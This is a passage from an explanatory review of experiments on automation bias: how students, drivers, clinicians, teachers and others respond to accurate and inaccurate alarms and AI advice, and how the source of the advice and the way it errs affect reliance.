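The last column follows from the other two if every announced failure counts as detected. Students with the weakest alarm caught about the same share of unannounced failures as students without an alarm, so the alarm added detections while barely reducing the students' own. Students with the best alarm caught only about a third of unannounced failures, though that figure rests on few events because the alarm missed one failure in sixteen. Omission errors became more likely as the alarm improved, but the total detected did not fall.

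Students who used the weak alarm did get worse at steering over the session, while the other groups improved. But they had started with the most accurate steering and finished level with the other groups, including the one with no alarm, so they were no worse off overall. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that the pooled result was less favourable because many of its studies included false alarms, which lead people to ignore the alarm. Frequent misses can also do serious harm. In a 2005 experiment that Onnasch and colleagues describe, people with a 60% reliable, miss-prone alarm did worse on the monitoring task than people with no alarm.

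A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how accurate the person is. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort products, half of them faulty, with an aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. They set the difficulty so that an unaided student's accuracy would fall between the two. They measured performance with d′ ("d-prime"), a standard score for how well someone separates faulty items from good ones. Unaided students scored 1.79, which means about 81% of decisions right if they passed faulty items as often as they rejected good ones. The 70% aid alone would have scored 1.05 and the 90% aid 2.6.

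Students with the weak aid scored 1.6, worse than unaided students. The same aid, which was right 70% of the time, might well have helped people who were right only 60% of the time. Students with the strong aid scored 2.0, which was not significantly better than unaided students. They did significantly better, scoring 2.48, only when they also learned after each decision whether they had been right. They would have scored higher by always following the strong aid. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate, giving its advice some weight however accurate it is, while also wanting to contribute themselves.

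In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 36 students classified shapes of varying difficulty as closer to a circle or an ellipse. They had an aid that was right 82% of the time, one that was right 50% of the time, or none. Students gave correct answers more slowly with the 50% aid than with no aid, and were no faster with the 82% aid. Good advice helped more on the difficult shapes. In a second experiment, aids of different reliability alternated at random, and students were then influenced less by an aid's reliability and more by whether each suggestion was correct. People seem to find it harder to learn how far to trust a source when it is mixed in with others, as it is for the engineer who receives accurate and inaccurate kinds of report in one queue.

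The 70% rule is no guide to how precise warnings about a rare problem need to be. When two answers are equally common, an aid that is right 50% of the time is no better than guessing, but warnings of a rare problem are valuable even if only half of them are true. At that precision, each of the engineer's warnings would raise the chance of a flaw from 2% to 50%. The engineer's original system classifies 90% of files correctly, well above the supposed 70% threshold, yet only 15.5% of its warnings are true.

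### Hazard warnings for drivers and labels for deepfakes

In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed young drivers dashcam clips lasting one to five seconds. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and the drivers had to say whether it was on the left or the right. A beep accompanied 80% of the clips. Drivers responded faster with a beep, even when it came a tenth of a second after the hazard began. A beep half a second before the hazard made responses roughly 400 milliseconds faster than no beep, but lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

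In the second experiment, half of the clips were safe, and 48 drivers first had to decide whether there was a hazard. The alarm was correct (a beep for a hazardous clip, silence for a safe one) 80% of the time for one group and 50% for the other. A beep did not measurably improve speed or accuracy on the hazardous clips in either group. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about 12 to 1 for speed and 19 to 1 for accuracy.

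The 50% group was right to ignore the beeps, which were as common in safe clips as in hazardous ones. In the 80% group, a beep was four times as likely with a hazard as without one, so drivers who ignored the beeps gave up some useful information. This may not have hurt their performance much, since average accuracy was already 93%. But on safe clips, drivers were quicker to answer that there was no hazard if they had heard a beep.

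Song and Wolfe attribute the change mainly to false alarms, but they acknowledge that the share of clips with hazards also fell, from all to half. In the first experiment, drivers knew a hazard was coming, and the beep only signaled when. Song and Wolfe's drivers also heard at least 20 false alarms in a session. Drivers in some simulator studies kept complying, but they heard eight or fewer. Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms rather than a certain rate. Their drivers were alert and had nothing else to do, so a tired or distracted driver might benefit more from the same beep.

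The last experiment concerns warnings presented as coming from an AI. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, recruited 400 people online and analysed the answers of 390. Participants judged whether pictures of faces were real or synthetic, and each picture carried a label from a supposed AI detector. The stated rate of real faces wrongly flagged was 3% for one detector and 30% for another. There was no detector, and half of the labels were wrong in both cases, so the experiment tested the effect of a stated false-alarm rate, not of experience with false alarms.

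Half of the participants first read about crimes committed with deepfakes. Among those who did not, 59% of answers agreed with a "synthetic" label from the 3% detector and 53% with one from the 30% detector, as Meyer would predict. But 74% agreed with a "real" label from the 30% detector, compared with 67% for the 3% detector. Zhou and colleagues think people may have reasoned that a detector that flags too much will rarely miss a fake. Dixon and colleagues reported the opposite effect, with false alarms making people trust the absence of an alarm less.

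A simpler reading of the same figures is that hearing of the higher false-alarm rate made people more likely to call any face real, while the labels influenced them about equally in both cases. With the 3% detector, people judged as synthetic 59% of the faces labelled "synthetic" and 33% of those labelled "real", a gap of 26 points. With the 30% detector, the shares were 53% and 26%, a gap of 27 points.

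Among people who had read about the crimes, compliance was instead higher with the 30% detector (63%) than with the 3% detector (57%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who see a high risk prefer a detector that flags too much. However, these participants rated the risk of deepfakes no higher than the others did, so the explanation is doubtful. People in both groups followed "real" labels more often than "synthetic" ones, which Zhou and colleagues compare to the way unlabelled news can seem truer when other stories carry warnings. But every group saw labels, so people may have been inclined to call most faces real anyway.

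## Clinicians given false AI findings among true ones

Most participants in the alarm experiments were students doing an unfamiliar task. Clinicians have years of training, and they can usually examine the same scan or chart as the AI. Researchers measure how much this helps by running reader studies, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases for which the researchers know the right answers, and some of the AI output the clinicians see is wrong.

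In the most informative design, each clinician judges every case twice, once with the AI output and once without it, several weeks apart so that they are unlikely to remember the images. If a clinician is right without the AI but wrong with it, the AI may have caused the error. Some researchers write the AI's output themselves so they can choose where the errors occur. Others run a real system and select cases on which it failed.

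In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers supplied a suggested category with each image and presented it as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists a good impression of the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) reports the results by experience level in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. The last column of the table is derived from the other two.

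| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over all 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

A radiologist who copied all 40 suggestions would have been right on 28 images, or 70%. Only the very experienced group did better, and only slightly. The inexperienced radiologists rejected about 20% of the correct suggestions, and they gave the correct category for about 20% of the images with incorrect ones. Unless they often replaced one wrong category with another, they rejected correct and incorrect suggestions at about the same rate, which means they could hardly tell them apart.

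Every image had an AI suggestion, so these figures compare images that had wrong suggestions with images that had correct ones. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions were harder to rate, the radiologists would have got some of them wrong even without AI. A wrong category can be too high or too low, so the figures mix false warnings with false reassurance.

### Experience and false warnings

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Commercial software had marked possible aneurysms on every scan. On ten scans it had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop in a vessel, and on the other ten all its marks were correct. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the marks and once without,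 at least four weeks apart, and rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm).

The three least experienced readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology. They gave the falsely marked places a confident all-clear in 19 of 30 ratings without the marks and in 7 with them, while their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The three moderately experienced readers went from 18 all-clears to 14, a change that could easily be chance. The three very experienced readers gave 19 all-clears both with and without the marks.

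The residents also gained the most from the correct marks. They found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the software, or about 11 more, but they also made 12 more needless MRI recommendations. Most people would accept that exchange, but the ratio depends on how common aneurysms were in the test. Kim and colleagues estimate that about 2% of people have one. At the error rates they quote for such software, scanning 1,000 people would produce about 18 correct flags and 162 false ones.

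With three readers at each level, one unusual person could account for much of a difference. The statistical tests also treat each rating as a separate observation, although each group of 30 ratings came from three people. Findings on the effect of experience differ in other mammogram experiments. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms after secretly shifting 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of the altered cases, and the least experienced were the most susceptible. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, an experiment with 15 mammography tasks, found no significant difference by experience. Its participants reached a wrong diagnosis 72% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

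Experienced radiologists may also resist false warnings less in a clinic than in a test. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. A false warning can therefore lead to a needless scan even when the radiologist doubts it.

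### When the AI misses a cancer

The aneurysm experiment included no scans on which the software had missed an aneurysm. Many of its readers assumed the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and showed little concern about what it might overlook. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested what happens when such confidence is misplaced. Ten readers from the breast-screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas.

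The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. A typical reader found about ten of these without the AI (median sensitivity 71%) and five or six with it (39%). The misses with the AI are omission errors, and the readers' better results without it show that they could have avoided many of them.

The test set also included 14 cases without cancer on which the AI had marked something. With the AI's help, the median share of these cases that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. In the journal article, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers conclude that "human readers may dismiss false-positive suggestions" and that vendors should therefore concentrate on reducing misses. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, goes further and describes the readers as maintaining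 good specificity. But a typical reader using the AI still wrongly recalled eight or nine of the 14 women. Unaided readers had also found these images difficult, wrongly recalling about 11 of the women.

Readers recalled fewer women in both groups when they had the AI. AuntMinnie reproduces a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false finding without the AI and two did so with it. The AI had placed three prompts on that case, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured the readers, or the readers may have dropped their own suspicions about places the AI left unmarked. In either case, trusting the AI's reassurance would explain both the improvement on healthy cases and the loss on missed cancers. Everyone read without the AI first, so a general drift towards fewer recalls in the second session could also have contributed.

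In eye-tracking data from cases where the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. At 25 seconds a case, the median time for cases with no prompts, that is a difference of less than one fixation. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes that the data explain the mechanism, because readers looked less at the cancers the AI had missed, but it is hard to see how so small a change could account for four or five missed cancers out of 14. The readers may have looked at the cancers and decided that they were harmless.

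When the AI marks a false finding, an expert can check that specific spot. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm experiment could recognise a marked spot as an ordinary vessel loop. When the AI misses something, the reader must search the whole image as carefully as if the AI had not been there. That may be why long experience protected readers from false marks in one experiment but not from the AI's misses in the other. The two experiments used different images and software, so the comparison is only suggestive.

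A false mark typically leads to another test, which costs money and worries the patient but usually reveals the mistake. When the AI fails to mark a cancer, nobody orders another test, and the cancer may go unnoticed until it causes symptoms or the woman is next screened. Vendors could reduce these misses by making the AI mark more places, but where cancer is rare, nearly all the extra marks would be false. The readers already took longer over cases with many marks, spending a median of 34 seconds on those with four or more.

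### How often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement

The size of the effect is hard to compare between experiments because researchers count it differently. The figures from Dratsch and colleagues cover only the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a fuller analysis of the experiment with 28 pathology experts mentioned earlier, reports errors as a share of all cases. Bad advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%.

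The 38 errors would be a larger share if the total included only cases in which the expert had been right without the AI and the AI was wrong. The mammography results look less extreme as a share of all cases. If the radiologists would otherwise have rated the 12 images as accurately as the other 28, the wrong suggestions caused errors in about 18% of the inexperienced group's ratings and 11% of the very experienced group's. An older review that Rosbach and colleagues cite put the figure at 6% to 11% in several medical fields.

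The pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that a certain genetic test requires. By that standard the AI did slightly more harm than good, but the experts' estimates also came closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, the mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Both results are possible because advice can improve most estimates while moving a few to the wrong side of the threshold.

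Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour-cell percentages, and the same expert might well have given a different answer two weeks later even without advice. A group that estimated twice without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

The experts made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown. They abandoned correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown (19 times each), but their average error in those cases was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4. They also moved closer to the AI's estimates in general when they were short of time. This fits the chemical-plant experiments, where students checked fewer alarms once they had a third task.

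Pathology experts with more years in the field moved less towards the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Giving the AI less weight protects experts from bad advice but can also make them miss out on good advice. The pathology results don't show whether the more experienced experts were better at telling the two apart. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the very experienced radiologists were better at this, since they agreed with right suggestions as often as their juniors did and rejected more of the wrong ones.

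### Nurses' assessments and doctors' experience of outcomes

The same problem arises when the AI predicts what will happen to a patient. In the experiment reported in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Depending on the condition, they saw no AI output, a percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, the patient's data with the relevant parts highlighted, or both the percentage and the highlighted data.

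Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These figures cover only the extremes, so they do not show whether the AI would help or harm on an ordinary shift. Misleading predictions led participants to treat emergencies as non-emergencies and vice versa. Highlighting the relevant data alongside the prediction made no significant difference.

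The AI did poorly on some cases that participants found easy on their own. Someone who could tell when to ignore it would have done better than the AI or an unaided nurse, but Morey and colleagues found that participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions. They think this was because the AI changed how participants assessed the patients, not because participants were lazy or deliberately deferred to it. Nearly all the participants were students, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of nursing experience.

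In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians learn from their patients' outcomes which AI judgements to distrust. In two experiments with 223 physicians in total, each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since recovery rates were the same in both groups.

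In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the "high-sensitivity" patients but only 56% of the 30 "low-sensitivity" patients, leaving about 13 of them untreated on average, compared with three in the other group. At those recovery rates, the false labels kept about five more patients ill in each session.

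Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups of patients, but the physicians' average ratings were 69.5 for "high-sensitivity" patients and 51 for the others. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether they took the drug or not, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians' average ratings were 67.6 and 47.2.

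Part of the problem is that the labels affected which evidence the physicians collected. They gave the drug to more "high-sensitivity" patients, so they saw more of them recover after taking it. In the second experiment, they left an average of 19 "low-sensitivity" patients untreated, so they could have noticed that untreated patients recovered just as often as treated ones. But people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the rating of 47.2 suggests that the physicians did this even where the AI had predicted little benefit.

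We cannot conclude that the physicians trusted the labels because they came from an AI. No group received labels from another source, and Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public without mentioning AI. In the first experiment, how reliable the physicians considered the AI did not predict how they used the drug. They also knew nothing about the disease beyond the labels and the outcomes, so it was reasonable to trust the labels at first, though less so after 60 patients.

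The result seems to conflict with the sorting experiment described earlier, in which feedback improved students' use of a strong aid, but the two groups received different feedback. The students learned after every decision whether it had been right. The physicians learned only whether a patient had recovered, and a patient can recover after a bad decision or stay ill after a good one. Feedback in medicine is often this indirect, and it may take months to arrive.

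### From the experiment to the clinic

These experiments expose clinicians to far more AI errors than they would usually meet at work.

| Experiment | Participants | AI output | Cases with wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Invented by the researchers | 30% |
| Pesapane and colleagues | 6 radiologists | Real, with some recommendations altered | 30% altered |
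| Kim and colleagues | 9 radiologists | Real commercial software | 50% |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers | Real commercial software | 47% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Real research system | About half |

If an AI's suggestions were wrong in 5% of cases instead of 30%, and inexperienced radiologists were as susceptible to each error as in the 2023 experiment, wrong suggestions would spoil about 3% of their ratings instead of 18%. But clinicians who see an AI err only once a month may be less likely to notice the error than participants who see several in an hour. In the engine-gauge experiment, the students with the most reliable alarm caught the smallest share of the failures it missed. High error rates in an experiment probably exaggerate how often the AI misleads people, but they could understate how likely each error is to mislead them.

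In the eye-tracking test, cancer was present in 26 of the 40 cases (65%) that the researchers classed as positive for the AI and in 14 of the 20 (70%) that they classed as negative, so the AI's overall verdict was practically worthless in this set. In real screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, and an AI that flags nothing is nearly always correct. The readers may have brought to the test a habit of trusting the AI when it flags nothing, which works well in their jobs. They would still miss some cancers because of this habit, but an experiment with so many planted errors cannot show how many.

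MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in ordinary screening, compared AI-supported mammogram reading with standard reading by two radiologists. If radiologists were missing many more cancers because the AI had not flagged them, more cancers should have appeared between screenings. Sánchez reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, and the AI-supported readers found more cancers at screening. Radiologists may still have missed some cancers because the AI had not flagged them, but the other cancers it helped find evidently offset those misses.

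Small experiments with real AI output can also show a benefit from AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 12 breast-screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists detected cancer more accurately with the AI than without it, according to RSNA, the North American radiology society. This is compatible with the experiments with planted errors, which measure what happens when the AI is wrong. The overall effect also depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much it helps when it is right.

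No patient's health depended on the answers in any of the reader studies. Responsibility for real patients might make clinicians check more carefully, but clinical work also brings long lists of cases and the fear of having to explain why they overruled an AI. The aneurysm readers' remarks suggest that this fear would make clinicians accept more false warnings. It does not give them a similar reason to look harder when the AI flags nothing, because a radiologist who misses the same cancer as the AI has not overruled it.

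## Experiments that change who issues the judgement and which way it errs

Clinicians do worse when an AI gives them a wrong finding, but they would presumably also do worse if a colleague or a textbook gave them the same finding. Their loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show that people favour machines. To test whether people do, an experimenter has to compare the AI with another source of the same advice.

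### Wrong information or a bias towards machines

In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could use conventional references and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model). Half had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

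Three other physicians graded the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only half of the cases in the flawed set contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the difference on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

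Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. No group in the trial received the same errors from a human consultant, and a fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis might persuade a physician whether a person or an AI wrote it. The trial also had no group without advice. The unaltered recommendations may have raised the comparison group's scores, in which case part of the 14-point difference came from help that the other group did not get.

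A hospital that gives its staff a chatbot has reason to worry about the result on either interpretation, but the choice of remedy depends on the cause. If physicians defer because they think computers are reliable, correcting that belief may help, but if the argument itself convinces them, they need a way to check arguments. The same group later tested one remedy, a nudge, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

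Researchers usually separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same advice, but telling a randomly chosen group that it comes from an AI and the rest that it comes from a person. Any reliable difference in how the groups respond then reflects what they believe about the source. The trust game described earlier used this design, and encouragement from a supposed AI had more effect than encouragement from a supposed expert.

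A label experiment alone cannot show whether people give an AI's advice too much weight. People who respond equally to both labels may be giving too much weight to both. People who give more weight to the AI may have good reason to think it more accurate than the average colleague. The comparison is therefore most useful when participants can see that the advice is wrong.

### Harsh and generous grades

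*Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI grading system. A list next to the exercise showed which of its five answers were correct. The proposed grade was harsh for some teachers, whose exercise had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and generous for the rest, whose exercise had only one and deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved one.

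| Proposed grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

A grade that is too harsh is something like a false warning about the student, and one that is too generous is something like a false all-clear. The AI label made teachers correct less of the harsh error but had no measurable effect on how much of the generous error they corrected. The estimate for generous errors is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh errors. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both kinds of error together, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

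Monash Business School's news item *AI blind spot* made the experiment's result sound larger and simpler than it was. It reports that the AI label "substantially reduced the likelihood of correction" and widened the gap by 22%. The 22% is the adjusted difference as a share of the gap under the colleague's label, whereas the raw averages differ by about 14%. Both figures measure how much error remained, not how many teachers failed to correct the grade. The same increase could come from a few more teachers leaving the 5 alone or from many teachers raising it slightly less.

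Monash Business School also describes younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The label had a significant effect in each of these groups but not in their counterparts. However, some of the confidence intervals overlap, and the paper advises caution about differences between the groups.

The label accounted for only a small part of the remaining error. Even when the proposed grade supposedly came from a colleague, teachers' average distance from the fair grade was nearly half of the original three-point error for harsh proposals and nearly two thirds for generous ones. Teachers were furthest from the fair grade when the proposal was too generous, whichever label it carried. Nobody graded the exercise without a proposed grade, so some of the distance may reflect the teachers' own habits, such as a reluctance to give any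 student a 2. Still, the figures support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's point that much of what looks like deference to a machine could also occur with a human adviser.

It is less clear why direction mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence in an AI. They base this on teachers' answers to questions about the grader's ability, fairness and other qualities. The teachers answered after giving their own grades, so the answers may partly justify the grades they had just given. The paper's account of these answers is also hard to reconcile. On average, teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations, but the statistical analysis treats the AI label as raising perceived ability when the grade was harsh.

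The teachers generally did not want AI to grade their students, and their average willingness was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. They still corrected a harsh grade less when it came from an AI, which is another case where people's behaviour did not match the trust they reported.

### Warnings about false news

In another experiment, warnings about false news had slightly more influence when they were attributed to AI. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) showed 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter eight social-media posts each, four of them false. One group saw no warnings. In the other groups, the false posts carried a warning attributed to the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool.

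All four warnings lowered trust in the false posts, and the AI's lowered it modestly more than the others. The AI's warning also reduced people's willingness to share the posts the most, while the one from other users did not reduce it significantly. Among people with little trust in news organisations, the AI's warning lowered trust in the posts more than any other, but it had no advantage among people with high trust in news organisations. Most participants leaned towards distrust, so the AI's overall advantage might disappear in a more trusting sample. Horne also cites an earlier experiment in which fact-checkers' labels deterred people from sharing false stories more effectively than an AI's.

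Every warning in Horne's experiment was true, so a participant who believed all of them made no mistakes. The experiment measures how persuasive the sources are, but not whether people would resist a false warning on a true story. In the trust game, the AI label had a large effect on advice to trust another player. This is evidence against concluding from Horne's experiment and the teacher experiment that an AI label strengthens criticism more than praise.

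### When the label makes little difference

*What is Human in Judgment?*, which compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public, also varied whether advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst. The members of the public came from nine countries, were aged 25 or under and had some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw the advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. Neither cadets nor the public changed their answers significantly more often for the AI than for the analyst.

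The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the source was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described it as extensively tested as when they described it as "still undergoing testing". The description made no significant difference in the public sample. The source's advice was no more accurate when it was described as extensively tested, so the cadets gained nothing by following it more often, though a well-tested source would normally deserve more weight.

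On the easier aircraft, the public changed a correct answer to match wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates were about 18% and 8%. In practice rounds without advice, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%. The public's score was barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer.

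The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task may not fully explain it. But the public sample took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were mostly men, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from military training.

*What is Human in Judgment?* also reports that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This looks like strong evidence that people discount AI advice, but the AI was right in only about half of the trials, so if the percentages are shares of all trials, participants rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations.

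More likely, the count includes people who had already given the correct answer. The paper defines following advice as changing one's answer to match it, so someone who agreed with the AI from the start would count as rejecting its advice. The number of trials fits this explanation. The 702 members of the public each completed five easy rounds, about 45% of them with an AI, which makes about 1,580 trials. The paper bases its percentages on 1,592 trials, so it cannot have removed many in which the person and the AI agreed. The 45% figure is therefore weak evidence of discounting.

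The public participants came from a sample of 9,000 adults that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had studied in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In the full sample, the differences between conditions were statistically significant, and people were especially likely to change their answers when the source was described as well tested. Small differences are easier to detect among 9,000 people than among 702, which may be one reason experiments on labels disagree.

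It is probably not the only reason, because some fairly large experiments have found no preference for algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Neither citizens nor civil servants followed an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. Citizens were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a social group, but it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare-benefit cases, had made officials more alert to the problem.

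Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found better evidence of discounting in a study of radiologists, separate from the fact-checking experiment discussed earlier. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own when the two overlapped.

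This is compatible with the mammography experiment, in which wrong suggestions misled many radiologists. Suppose a radiologist moves only half as far towards the AI's estimate as its record justifies. When the AI is wrong and the radiologist was nearly undecided, that move may still turn a correct judgement into an error. Over many cases, the radiologist will also lose much of the benefit of the AI's correct predictions.

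### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Qazi and colleagues compared physicians given wrong advice with physicians given right advice. Goulas and colleagues compared responses to an AI's advice with responses to the same advice from a colleague. Agarwal and colleagues compared the weight radiologists gave an AI with the weight they should have given it. The same reviewer could lose accuracy when given wrong advice, treat advice from people and machines alike, and still rely too little on a good system. Studies using these three comparisons could therefore report automation bias, no bias and discounting, respectively, in that reviewer.

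The choice of participants matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who judged matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their work. The rest, in which experts did something close to their real job, found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also used experts doing suitable tasks.

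Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check the AI properly. People paid by the task earn more by finishing quickly. The survey is only a rough guide, since it does not combine effect sizes, and the three groups it describes add up to ten studies rather than nine. Experts are also hard to recruit, and an experiment with a dozen can easily miss a real effect.

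Expertise does not fully protect people from being misled by AI. The Greek teachers were judging schoolwork, which is part of their job, and Sánchez reports that even very experienced radiologists did much worse on mammograms when given wrong suggestions. Ziadeh and Knoche's explanation may apply better to people who just want to finish than to those who examine the case and find the AI's answer convincing.

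Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when a case is ambiguous or requires a prediction about the future. When the data clearly point one way, people may ignore the AI's output. Researchers could therefore find more deference in an experiment with many borderline cases than in one with clear cases, even with the same participants and system.

Extra work can change how people respond to an AI even if their opinion of it stays the same. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

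Whether effort pushes the engineer toward accepting or dismissing reports in the queue depends on how the company has set up the work. If closing a report as false requires a written explanation but accepting it takes one click, the engineer will probably accept more false reports. If accepting a report means an afternoon of rewriting code, the engineer has a reason to dismiss true ones. Someone who looked only at the decisions could mistake the first pattern for trust in the system and the second for distrust.

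Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for good performance, which might be expected to make people more careful, had no consistent effect. Higher stakes may still matter, because a small bonus is very different from responsibility for a patient. But the result suggests that paying crowd workers for accuracy won't make them behave like professionals.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic characteristics. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes a week earlier, in a survey they presented as unrelated to the task. People sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, but they also changed more figures that were already correct. With a very accurate system, there would be fewer errors for them to catch and more correct figures they might wrongly change.

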